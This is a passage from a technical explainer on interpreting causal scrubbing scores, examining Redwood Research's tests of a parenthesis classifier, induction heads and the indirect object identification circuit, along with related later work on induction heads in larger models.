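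Resampling doesn't entirely remove the problem of unusual activations either. Each replacement is realistic, but several together may form a combination that never occurs. Suppose two components, S1 and S2, both record the same feature, which is "yes" in half of items, and a third, C, records a feature that is "yes" in 90% of items. The label equals C's value. The model outputs C's value when S1 and S2 agree, as they always do on real inputs, and "no" when they disagree.

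The hypothesis that only C matters is reasonable here. Under Redwood's algorithm, S1 and S2 are unimportant parents of the same node, so they share one random input, still agree, and leave the output unchanged. The score is 100%. If the tester draws S1 and S2 from separate inputs, they disagree half the time. The scrubbed model then outputs "no" on half of the 90% of items whose label is "yes", for an error rate of 45%. With shuffled labels, the error rate is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The score is

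(0.18 − 0.45) / (0.18 − 0) = −150%

The shared random input is a compromise. Redwood's researchers believe the inputs to a scrubbed model should keep some of their usual correlations, but they aren't sure which ones matter.

### Reading the percentage

The last example gave a negative score because the scrubbed model did worse than one whose outputs were unrelated to the labels. The formula allows this because the baseline is the result of one particular bad hypothesis, and other hypotheses can give worse results.

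A score can also exceed 100% if the scrubbed model has a lower loss than the original. This can happen when the hypothesis leaves out a component that normally raises the loss. For example, the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. If a tester treats these heads as unimportant, scrubbing replaces their outputs with those from another prompt, which lower the logits of that prompt's names instead. The scrubbed model could then prefer the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 small does.

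Redwood's appendix describes another way the scrubbed model can make smaller errors than the original. If the tester splits a noisy term in the model's output into two parts and draws each from a different input, the noise partly cancels, and the errors shrink even though the tester has explained nothing about the noise.

Redwood Research calls the percentage an arithmetic aid that is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It puts losses on a convenient scale for comparison, and scores closer to 100% mean that the hypothesis predicts the model's average loss more accurately. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that improvements on some inputs can offset damage on others, so a hypothesis can predict the average accurately for the wrong reason.

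Vague hypotheses tend to score higher, so the score is not a percentage of understanding either. In the toy case, a hypothesis whose only claim is that the model's whole output matters scores 100%, the same as the full hypothesis, because it lets the program swap one "yes" for another.

The gap between the baseline and original losses also varies between tests. It is 4.30 in the parenthesis test described below and 0.053 in the induction test, so one percentage point of the score corresponds to a difference in loss of 0.043 in the first test and about 0.0005 in the second.

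### The parenthesis classifier and its baseline

Redwood's classifier for strings of parentheses shows how much the score depends on the baseline. It is a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. On randomly generated strings, it is right 99.99% of the time, with an average loss of 0.0003.

In the basic hypothesis, two heads check the first parenthesis and the counts, while a third checks the nesting. The third head works from right to left, so it checks that each opening parenthesis has a later one that closes it.

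Suppose the reference input is the balanced string `(())`, which passes both checks. The outputs of the first two heads can come from other strings that pass the first check, such as `())(()` for one head and `()))((` for the other. The third head's output can come from `()))`, whose only opening parenthesis is closed. Everything else that feeds into the model's output can come from a random string, such as `)(((`. None of these four strings is balanced, but the hypothesis implies that the scrubbed model will still output "balanced".

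Redwood Research reports that this hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss before the researchers added their accounts of where the heads get their information. They estimated each loss from 2,000 scrubbed inputs.

The baseline, the loss with shuffled labels, was 4.30. Giving each of the two answers a probability of 50% would produce a loss of only 0.69. The baseline is so much higher because the model almost always gives one answer a probability close to 1. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so after shuffling, the model's answer differs from the label on 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 38% of all strings. For the overall loss to average 4.30, the loss on those strings must average about 11, as if the model had given the shuffled label a probability of one in 70,000.

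An alternative baseline is a constant guess, which gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced without looking at it. Its loss is

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.57

The table gives the score for each hypothesis on both scales.

| What the test used | Loss | Accuracy | Score with shuffled labels as 0% | Score with the constant guess as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
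| The three heads and their checks | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| The same, plus sources for the first two heads | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| The same three heads, plus sources for the third | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| All of these claims | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

On Redwood's scale, a guess that ignores the string would score 87%, above the 72% for the complete explanation. A constant guess also does well in the toy case. A model that always outputs "yes" is wrong only when both a and b are "no", so its error rate is 1/4, the same as for the hypothesis that only a matters. If the constant guess were the baseline, that hypothesis would score 0%.

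Redwood's researchers chose shuffled labels because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does. Someone with no idea could propose that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated. Scrubbing under this hypothesis gives each item a random output from the model, so the result is the same as shuffling. Claiming nothing therefore scores 0%, which is a natural starting point for the scale.

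The researchers acknowledged after publication that they should have included the constant guess in their results. They still considered the complete explanation meaningful, because a scrubbed model stays as confident as the original, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expected that rescaling its outputs to make it less confident would bring its loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures give this view some support, because the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. Its outputs therefore carry information about the string, but much less than a reader might infer from a score of 72%.

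The losses also show why it matters that the program makes all the replacements together. Adding sources for the first two heads raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.53, and adding sources for the third raised it from 0.30 to 0.68. If these increases of 0.23 and 0.38 had simply added up, the complete hypothesis would have had a loss of 0.91. Its loss was 1.22, so testing the two sets of replacements separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

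### High scores for flawed claims

The parenthesis experiments also show that a single score is weak evidence about which claims are right. Redwood's researchers first hypothesized that two of the heads check only for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which scored 88%. Adding a check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%, so the first version was wrong about what the heads compute. The researchers noted that the 88% alone would not have made the error obvious. The incorrect feature usually agrees with the correct one, so most of the swaps it permits are harmless.

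The researchers found something similar when testing where the first two heads get their information. Their hypothesis that a head in the first layer supplies the proportion of opening parentheses in the string scored 88%. When they randomly replaced that head's output, the score fell only to 84%. The difference was larger than chance would explain, so the head does matter. But someone who saw only the 84% score might have thought an explanation without the head was nearly as good.

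In one case, a more specific hypothesis got a higher score. The third head reads information at every position in the string, and an early hypothesis about what it uses scored 77%. The researchers then specified which parts of that information matter and let the program draw the rest from other strings, which raised the score to 81%. Splitting the information further raised it to 84%.

They concluded that these gains were not legitimate. Some strings that pass the check at a given position still carry a sign that they are unbalanced, which the hypothesis left out. When the program took everything at that position from one such string, the sign stayed intact and often caused the model to answer wrongly. When it mixed parts from several strings, the sign became weaker, so the model did better. But a hypothesis that allows the parts to be drawn separately also allows them to be drawn together,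 which gives the original 77%.

A few months after publication, one of the method's developers commented on Redwood Research's write-up that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. By then, their position was "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They credited Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, with pressing the point. They proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model, and using causal scrubbing scores to guide the search for explanations.

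## Testing the induction hypothesis

Redwood Research tested the induction explanation on a small language model with two layers, eight attention heads in each, and no MLPs. The hypothesis consisted of three claims, about where the induction heads get their queries, keys and values, and the claim about keys included an account of how the previous-token head works. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss that the induction heads account for. The researchers then revised it five times, and the last version recovered 89%.

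### The heads, the text and the amount to explain

The researchers found two induction heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, by looking at attention patterns on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". When the current token had occurred before, these heads often attended to the token that had followed it, and otherwise they often attended to the first token in the text.

The test passages came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The researchers built their list of allowed last tokens by comparing two ways of predicting what follows a token A. The first uses only how often each token B follows A in the whole collection. The second starts from that frequency, then raises the log odds of B by a constant β for each earlier A in the current text that was followed by B, and lowers them by β for each earlier A followed by something else. If B follows A 10% of the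 time in general and β is 1, two earlier occurrences of AB raise the log odds of B from −2.2 to −0.2, which is a probability of 45%. A token went on the list if the second method predicted the token after it better, on average, by some small threshold.

This filter favours the hypothesis. The researchers report that the same experiments recover less of the loss when they include every token.

On the filtered passages, the model's average loss was 0.160. The researchers then replaced the output of both induction heads with their output on another text, while the other six heads in the layer still received the actual text. The loss rose by 0.053 to 0.213, and this rise is the amount to explain. A loss of 0.160 corresponds to a typical probability of 85% for the right token, and 0.213 to 81%.

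A score of 0% in this test therefore means a loss of 0.213, and 100% means 0.160. The score covers only what the two induction heads add, not how the rest of the model gets the loss down to 0.213 without them.

The researchers paired each passage with one other text and used the same pairs in every experiment. This reduces the chance that one hypothesis scores better than another only because its random pairings were more favorable.

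### The usual explanation recovers 35%

Before testing the whole hypothesis, the researchers tested its three parts separately. In each test, they replaced only the inputs that should not matter if that part is correct.

- When the induction heads' values depended only on the token embedding, the model recovered 90% of the loss.
- When the keys depended only on the previous-token head, and on that head only through the preceding token, it recovered 79%.
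- When the queries depended only on the token embedding, it recovered 51%.

With all three restrictions together, it recovered 35%. In units of loss, the scrubbed model scored

0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053 = 0.194

so 0.034 of the 0.053 remained unexplained.

The score for queries is low partly because the program introduces false information, not just because it removes information. Several first-layer heads attend heavily to the current position, so at the last "urs" in the Dursley passage they add a transformed copy of "urs" to the residual stream. During training, the induction heads can learn to read that copy along with the embedding itself. The hypothesis treats the first-layer output as unimportant, so the program takes it from the other text. If that text has "goal" at the same position, the query now contains the embedding of "urs" and a transformed copy of "goal".

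Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction heads paper and asked them to guess the score. The guesses were roughly right, and Redwood's researchers weren't very surprised by the 35% either. The write-up doesn't give the guesses, so this is only informal evidence, but it counts against the claim that induction heads turned out to be less well understood than their discoverers believed. The score would mainly surprise someone who learned the three steps from a diagram and took them for a full account.

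### Five refinements

The table lists all six versions of the hypothesis. The losses and the products in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Version | Query | Key | Value | All together | Loss | Query × key × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 | 36% |
| 1. Average first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 | 63% |
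| 2. Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 | 77% |
| 3. Four heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 | 92% |
| 4. Three heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 | 86% |
| 5. Typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 | 88% |

**Average first-layer attention.** The first revision dealt with the transformed copies by letting the induction heads use every first-layer head, but only through that head's average attention. For queries and values, the program took from the actual text what each first-layer head reads at the current position. For keys, it did the same at the preceding position, since heads other than 0.0 might also attend there on average. All the attention weights came from the other text, so the induction heads couldn't benefit when a first-layer head changed its attention to suit the passage. The joint score rose by 27 points,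 more than in any later revision. The score for values reached 97% and stayed there for the rest of the experiment.

In the Dursley passage, the token before "urs" is " D" both times. Matching both tokens would give a head better evidence for "ley" than matching only one. The researchers therefore let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it, which raised the joint score to 76%. This was the smallest set of positions they tried that captured nearly all of the improvement.

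The researchers also considered that the gain might come from the head favouring some B tokens over others, whatever came before them. The wider window covers this case too, because the key at B can now depend on B itself, so the higher score is consistent with both explanations.

**Four heads left intact.** The next problem came from how the test treated certain first-layer heads. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to every copy of the current token. In one passage, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" to all the earlier ones. A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, which are the same for every copy of a token, so its output is the same as if it had attended only to the current position.

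Replacing the head's attention weights with those from another text can make most of its output wrong. In the other text, the head may put only 0.3 of its weight on the current position and the rest on copies of the same token elsewhere. In the actual passage, those other positions contain unrelated tokens. The previous-token head caused a similar problem whenever it attended to something other than the preceding token. The researchers therefore ran all four heads on the actual text, without replacements, when computing queries and keys. The joint score reached 91%.

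The researchers were happy with the 91% but not with the hypothesis, which lets four heads pass on anything they compute from the whole passage without specifying what that is. For the queries, the next version treated heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they attended only to the current position, using the split into an estimate and an error described earlier. For the keys, they went back to the "last three tokens" version.

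The joint score fell to 86%, but they preferred this version because it is a stronger hypothesis and permits more replacements. The separate scores support their choice. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%, so the simple description of these three heads captures nearly all of what they contribute to the query. The rest of the drop came from the keys, where the previous-token head again used attention weights from another text.

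The last revision describes some cases in which the previous-token head does not attend to the preceding token. In "I've", for instance, the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers called a position atypical if the preceding token was "a", "an" or part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe, or if the current token was "to" or a full stop. They took the head's attention at each position from a text in which that position had the same label, typical or atypical.

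The key score rose from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%. (A later sentence in the write-up gives the key scores as 94% and 97%, which doesn't match its list of results.) This is the only version in which the allowed replacements depend on a feature of the text, since the others only restrict which heads and positions matter. The researchers called the rule clearly somewhat wrong because it groups together positions where the head does different things. For instance, the head attends two tokens back after "a".

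Redwood's researchers took the hypothesis that scored 35% from earlier work, then revised it after seeing where each version fell short, eventually reaching 89%. This probably inflates the later scores only a little, because there were so few revisions, but testing the revised hypotheses on a new model would be a better check.

Neither the first nor the final version of the hypothesis includes the claim that the head matches identical tokens. The final version adds three details to the usual explanation: the query draws on several first-layer heads, both the query and the key reflect a few recent tokens, and the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token.

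### Multiplying the separate scores

In every row of the table, the product of the three separate scores is within 1.5 percentage points of the joint score. For the usual explanation, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured joint score was 35%.

A learner can see how three claims that each look at least half right on their own can together form a hypothesis that is mostly wrong. This would make sense if the induction heads contributed only when the query, key and value all worked, and if the replacements damaged each of these independently.

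This pattern comes from only one experiment, and four of the six rows hardly test it. When shortfalls are small, adding them gives almost the same prediction as multiplying the scores. In the "last three tokens" row, the shortfalls of 13, 9 and 3 points add up to 25, which predicts 75%. Multiplying predicts 77%, and the result was 76%. The two rules clearly disagree only for the usual explanation, where adding predicts 20%, and to a lesser extent for the first revision, where adding predicts 59%.

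The pattern also fails in the parenthesis experiment. There the shared claims scored 93%, and adding each account of where the heads get their information lowered the score to 88% and 84%. Multiplying the two proportional reductions predicts

0.93 × (0.88 / 0.93) × (0.84 / 0.93) = 79%

for the complete hypothesis, but it scored 72%.

### A stricter test of the same kind of model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeated much of this work in 2023 with path patching, using all tokens and the stricter token-by-token metric described earlier. The induction heads in their two-layer model were also 1.5 and 1.6.

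| Version | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Adds the same positions through all first-layer heads | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Adds a three-token match | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Adds "parroting" by head 1.5 | – | – | – | 73.5% |

Both experiments test the claim that values depend only on the token embedding, but it scored 90% in Redwood's and 64% here. The stricter metric and the wider range of text probably explain most of the gap. The rule about multiplying scores fails here too. It predicts 17% for the usual explanation and 35% for the next version, but the measured scores are 28.2% and 48.6%.

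A passage about the jazz musician Jon Batiste shows how the choice of metric matters. It mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". In Redwood's average, this improvement would offset a higher loss on another token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count the improvement as a failure to explain the model, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the heads do on each input.

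The refinements partly overlap with Redwood's. In both, the induction heads used the current token as transformed by first-layer heads, and matching three tokens worked better than matching one. In this study, the researchers linked the longer match to head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens.

The last addition, parroting, is new. The patched model did badly on tokens such as "Newport" and "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") that had already appeared in the passage, even when the preceding tokens did not match. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that head 1.5 also makes the model more likely to predict a token simply because it has already appeared, which they call parroting. This requires the head's key to depend on the token it attends to, and allowing that raised the score by 18 points. Redwood's three-token window already allowed the key to depend on B, so some of the gain that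 seemed to come from longer matches may have come from parroting.

They also measured the three-token version on two smaller sets of tokens, one where induction helps and one where copying an earlier token helps but not necessarily because of induction. From the changes in loss they report, the hypothesis explains about 76% on the first and 46% on the second. The figures for the full dataset are harder to interpret, because the paper gives the baseline as 0.702 in one place and 0.432 in another, and neither yields 55.2% from the reported change of 0.244. The difference between the two smaller sets does not depend on this baseline, and it suggests that much of the shortfall arises because the heads also do something other than induction.

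### Where queries and keys come from in later models

Work since 2023 has mostly studied larger models with MLPs. None of it repeats Redwood's test, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 35% or the 89%, but several results are relevant to the separate claims.

The closest comparison is *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026), which traced the inputs to one induction head in a twelve-layer model with 127 million parameters. Two previous-token heads supplied 53% and 35% of the key, and removing both cut the induction head's average attention to the right position in repeated random text from 0.70 to 0.01. For the query, 51% came through the first layer's MLP and 18% through a first-layer head that attends to the current token. Redwood's results point the same way. Previous-token heads supply most of the key, but the query does not come straight from the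 embedding.

The same model has another dependency that the usual explanation leaves out. The previous-token heads rely on a constant vector that the first MLP writes at every position, which lets them attend by position alone. When Fittschen and colleagues set the MLP's output to zero, one previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but when they replaced the output with its average, the attention was 1.00. A reader using only zero ablation could conclude that the head needs information from the MLP, when it needs only the constant. Resampling avoids this mistake because the MLP's output on any other text contains much the same constant.

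Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand. They started with a random model and wrote in the constant, two previous-token heads, four induction heads, and heads that copy the current token. After training on 30 million words, this model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started entirely at random. A model that started with all the internal layers of one already trained on English reached 70.9. This is strong evidence that the circuit can provide the whole early benefit of the previous training. The heads also behaved as intended. Before any training, the hand-built induction heads put 74% to 81% of their attention on the right position in repeated random text, and induction heads formed in the same places during training. The result is weaker evidence that the circuit describes everything the trained model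 does, because the model could add to the circuit as it trained. Fittschen and colleagues also note that their circuit covers only exact, short repeats.

Barez and colleagues still describe the previous-token head and induction head as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model, and say the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. Their claim about the two-layer model is right if "sufficient" means that two such heads can continue a repeated pattern. If it means that this description reproduces what the induction heads contribute on ordinary text, Redwood's 35% result contradicts the claim for the model Redwood tested.

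A result in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) also points to the early layers. Huang gave GPT-2 small four random words followed by the first three again, and measured its prediction of the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn. Of the five whose removal did the most damage, four were in the first two layers and one was in the last. This fits a process that depends on early layers preparing the tokens, but Huang does not claim that these heads compute induction. Their effect was not reliably more specific to this task than that of random heads when compared with an arithmetic task, and setting a head to zero may disrupt the model for other reasons.

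Huang also found a coding mistake that anyone repeating such experiments could make. An attention layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before returning a result. Zeroing a slice of that result therefore removes part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. The mistaken method and the correct one picked entirely different sets of five heads.

### Longer matches and looser ones

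Both tests of the two-layer model found that matching three tokens works better than matching one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports that in a larger model, some induction heads respond to long matching prefixes and others to short ones.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how a head's attention to an earlier token depends on how many tokens just before it match the most recent ones. The test covered all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels, and compared the attention each earlier token received with the head's average at the same distance. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.8 times, and those after a match of three or more tokens 4.6 times. Of the 107 heads that attended much more than average to tokens after one-token matches, 101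 increased their attention by at least half when the match was longer.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) offers a way to connect the strict and loose versions. It proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from imperfect matches, much as older statistical language models smoothed their word counts. The circuit approaches strict matching and counting as its attention weights become very large. The proof does not show that any trained model does this.

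Token matching cannot fully explain which earlier occurrence of a token induction heads use in Mistral-7B. Oskin selected heads that predict well by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and compared them with a rule that uses the occurrence with the longest match. In about a tenth of cases, the heads were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly four-fifths of those cases, the occurrence the heads used shared no preceding token with the current text. Often it came from the same scene or referred to the same person. Oskin did not ablate these heads, so the evidence covers where they attend and what followed there, not their effect on the model.

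In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic examined what such heads match instead. They split the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are components that respond to recognisable properties of the text. They then gave the model a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The heads that copied "Sally" attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

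With "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two matches that contributed to the same attention score. In the first, a feature for "Mary" in the query interacted with a feature for "token after Mary" in the key. The second was a match on names of aunts and uncles. The usual explanation describes the first match correctly but omits the second. They call even this two-part account "a dramatic oversimplification" because other interactions also contribute.

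*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied heads in the same model across a wide range of text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. One matched rhyming line endings. From "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" and predicted another line break. Others matched words across languages or matched "aunt" with "uncle".

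The rhyming head was unusual only in where it attended. It copied the token at that position just as a literal induction head would. The two-layer experiments showed a similar contrast in a much simpler setting. Redwood's claim about values needed one small correction to reach 97%, and the remaining revisions were to its claims about queries and keys. Matching is therefore a better place than copying to look for failures of the usual explanation in other models.

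### How much copying depends on induction heads

Induction heads are still important despite these complications. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to learn the pattern in a synthetic sequence as they read it. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

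*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used the weights of GPT-2 small to find groups of heads that can pass information to each other. The five identified induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the model's gain from induction, and a group of thirty heads that includes them accounted for 94.7%. Some of the other twenty-five heads may prepare information for the induction heads, and some may copy by another route, but removing the whole group cannot distinguish these cases.

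*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, by Feucht, Todd and colleagues, reports two routes for copying in Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta. Token induction heads copy text exactly, one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, which also makes them useful for translation. When the researchers ablated the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings well, and it paraphrased passages it would otherwise have repeated exactly. When they ablated the concept heads, it became worse at translating words and finding synonyms.

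Neither ablation had much effect on copying ordinary English words, because either set of heads can do that without the other. A tester who removed one set and measured only English copying could easily conclude that those heads play no part in it.

These results also limit how far the two-layer experiment generalises. When Mistral-7B processes novels, under 2% of its attention goes to the classic induction target, the token after the last occurrence of the current one. Oskin excludes attention to uninformative tokens from this figure. The ablations show that a small share of attention can still matter a great deal for particular predictions. But Redwood filtered for passages where induction was likely to help, and larger models have many other ways to use earlier text.

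## Testing the indirect object identification circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI paper's five authors, later ran causal scrubbing on the circuit as part of his work at Redwood Research and published the results in a forum comment. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference in one experiment and 22% in the other, compared with 87% in the paper's own test.

### Which paths each experiment allowed

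Variengien used 100 prompts and paired each with another prompt that had the same template but different random names. For example, he might pair "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Paths in the circuit received the actual prompt, and all other paths received the paired one.

He took the list of paths from the paper's circuit diagram, which shows where in the sentence each head acts and whether its output goes to the queries, keys or values of the next heads.

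The diagram leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running normally while they traced and tested the circuit. Variengien therefore tried two ways of handling them.

| Part of the model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between one circuit head and the next | Direct connections and routes through any MLP | Direct connections only |
| Name movers' keys and values, at IO and S1 | Embeddings and MLPs | The first MLP and everything that feeds into it |
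| S-inhibition heads' queries at END | Embeddings and MLPs | Anything earlier in the model |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads' queries at S2 | Embeddings and MLPs | Anything earlier in the model |
| Duplicate-token heads' keys and values, and previous-token heads' values, at S1 and IO | Embeddings and MLPs | Anything earlier in the model |
| Logit difference kept | 1.854 (50%) | 0.831 (22%) |

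In Experiment 1, information could travel from an induction head to an S-inhibition head through any MLP, but not through a head outside the circuit or a circuit head at the wrong position. This setup is the closer match to the paper's claim, which is about attention heads. It is also generous, because an MLP can transform the information in any way, and the result counts in the hypothesis's favor even though the hypothesis doesn't describe that computation.

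Experiment 2 removed the MLPs between circuit heads and limited the name movers' keys and values to what came through the first MLP. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues made this MLP a sensible choice. When they knocked it out alone, the average logit difference changed sign. Their test of whether the name movers copy names also used each name's vector after this MLP.

Experiment 2 allowed more paths where information first enters the circuit, because it let the model use any earlier head there, including heads outside the circuit. The fall from 50% to 22% therefore combines the effects of removing some paths and adding others. The added paths probably helped, so removing the MLP routes alone probably caused a drop of more than 28 points. Experiment 2 also tested a stricter claim than the paper's evidence supported, because the paper's path patching had allowed routes through MLPs.

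### The spread across prompts

Variengien reported the two scores as 50% ± 57 and 22% ± 64. The second number in each pair is the standard deviation across prompts, not the uncertainty in the average. In Experiment 1, a prompt one standard deviation above the average kept 107% of the logit difference, and a prompt one standard deviation below it had −7%, which means the wrong name had a slightly higher logit.

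The uncertainty in the average is much smaller. With 100 prompts, the standard error is

57 / √100 = 5.7 percentage points

for Experiment 1 and 6.4 for Experiment 2. The 95% ranges are about 39% to 61% and 9% to 35%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the experiments. These ranges apply only to prompts built from the same templates. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later studied whether the circuit generalises to other prompt formats.

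The comment also gives the results in logits, as 1.854 ± 2.127 and 0.831 ± 2.127. The second 2.127 looks like a copying mistake. If the first 2.127 is 57% of the original logit difference, the original was about 3.7, and the second should be 64% of that, or about 2.4. The mistake doesn't affect the averages.

In the original model, the standard deviation was about 1.1, or around 30% of the average. Scrubbing in Experiment 1 therefore halved the average and roughly doubled the standard deviation. The original model prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of prompts. If the results followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would have done so on about 19% in Experiment 1 and 37% in Experiment 2.

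Variengien did not know what caused the variation, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small. The random pairing may also contribute, since each paired prompt has its own names, and some may disrupt the circuit more than others.

### Logit difference is not loss

The induction scores measure loss recovered, whereas Variengien's scores are shares of the logit difference:

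share kept = scrubbed logit difference / original logit difference

If the model's output didn't depend on the names in the prompt, it would favour "Mary" over "John" about as often as the reverse, so the average difference would be close to 0.

A logit difference of 3.7 makes the correct name about 40 times as probable as the repeated one. Keeping about half of that difference, 1.854, leaves the correct name 6.4 times as probable, which is much less than half of the original ratio. At 0.831, it is 2.3 times as probable.

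There is also no fixed way to convert the score into loss recovered. Suppose the model only had to choose between the two names. With a logit difference of d, its log loss would be

ln(1 + e^(−d))

which is 0.024 for d = 3.7, 0.146 for d = 1.85 and 0.693 for d = 0. Now consider two scrubbed models that both keep 50% of the logit difference:

- One keeps exactly half on every prompt. Its loss is 0.146, so it recovers (0.693 − 0.146) / (0.693 − 0.024) = 82% of the loss.
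- The other keeps everything on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Its average loss is 0.359, so it recovers 50%.

The large spread in Variengien's results means that the true figure could be far from 82%, but he did not report losses.

Logit difference also depends only on the model's outputs for the two names. On average, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names in the prompt. A scrubbed model could put nearly all its probability on "the" and still keep 100% of the logit difference, as long as the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by the usual margin. The test therefore covers how the model selects between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

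For these reasons, the 50% for IOI doesn't mean researchers understood this circuit better than the induction heads, which scored 35%. The induction score also measures only what two heads add to a model whose performance depends mostly on its other parts, while the IOI score measures the model's whole preference for one name over the other.

### How the paper measured 87%

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept each circuit head's output only at the positions where the head is supposed to be active, and replaced all other head outputs with an average. The outputs they kept make up 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and position. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original.

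The result depends on which prompts go into the average. An early version of the work averaged over IOI prompts with the same template. Mean-ablating the duplicate-token heads and induction heads then had surprisingly little effect, even though these heads were supposed to detect the repeated name.

This happened because every prompt in the average contained a repeated name. Suppose a duplicate-token head's output has one part that identifies the name and another that indicates a repeat. Averaging over many prompts blurs the first part, because the names differ, but leaves the second intact. Later heads still received the information that a name had occurred twice, so the ablation did not remove what the detecting heads contributed.

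"Interpretability in the Wild" solves this by averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so the average no longer indicates a repeat. The paper still averages within each template, so that a given position always has the same grammatical role. This keeps general information, such as the fact that a name belongs at a certain position, and removes the information needed to choose between the names.

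Even with this correction, 87% is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when they removed groups of heads from both the simple circuit and the full model, the two often behaved very differently, which showed that the simple circuit was missing important parts.

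The simple circuit could score so well because some heads reduce the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed only the two negative name movers from the 26-head circuit, its logit difference rose from 3.10 to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. A circuit that omits both helpful and harmful heads can therefore score close to 100%.

### Why scrubbing gave a lower score

Variengien gave two explanations for the gap between 87% and 50%. One is that resampling ablation destroys more than mean ablation in this case. The average over three-name prompts favours no particular name, whereas an activation from the Tom and Anna prompt carries specific wrong information. If a head outside the circuit normally helps the name movers avoid "John", resampling may make them avoid "Tom" instead, which doesn't help in a sentence about John and Mary.

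Later measurements of the same circuit support this explanation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also reports lower scores with resampling than with mean ablation. Resampling does not always give the lower score, though. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated circuits with swapped activations, and some of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero under mean ablation.

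Variengien's other explanation is that causal scrubbing keeps only specific paths, while the paper's test kept whole heads. He gave the example of the induction heads and the name movers. On the John and Mary prompt, it works as follows:

1. At the second "John" (S2), the induction heads write information into the residual stream about where the first "John" was.
2. The S-inhibition heads carry this information, through their values, to the name movers' queries at END. The circuit diagram includes this path, and both tests keep it.
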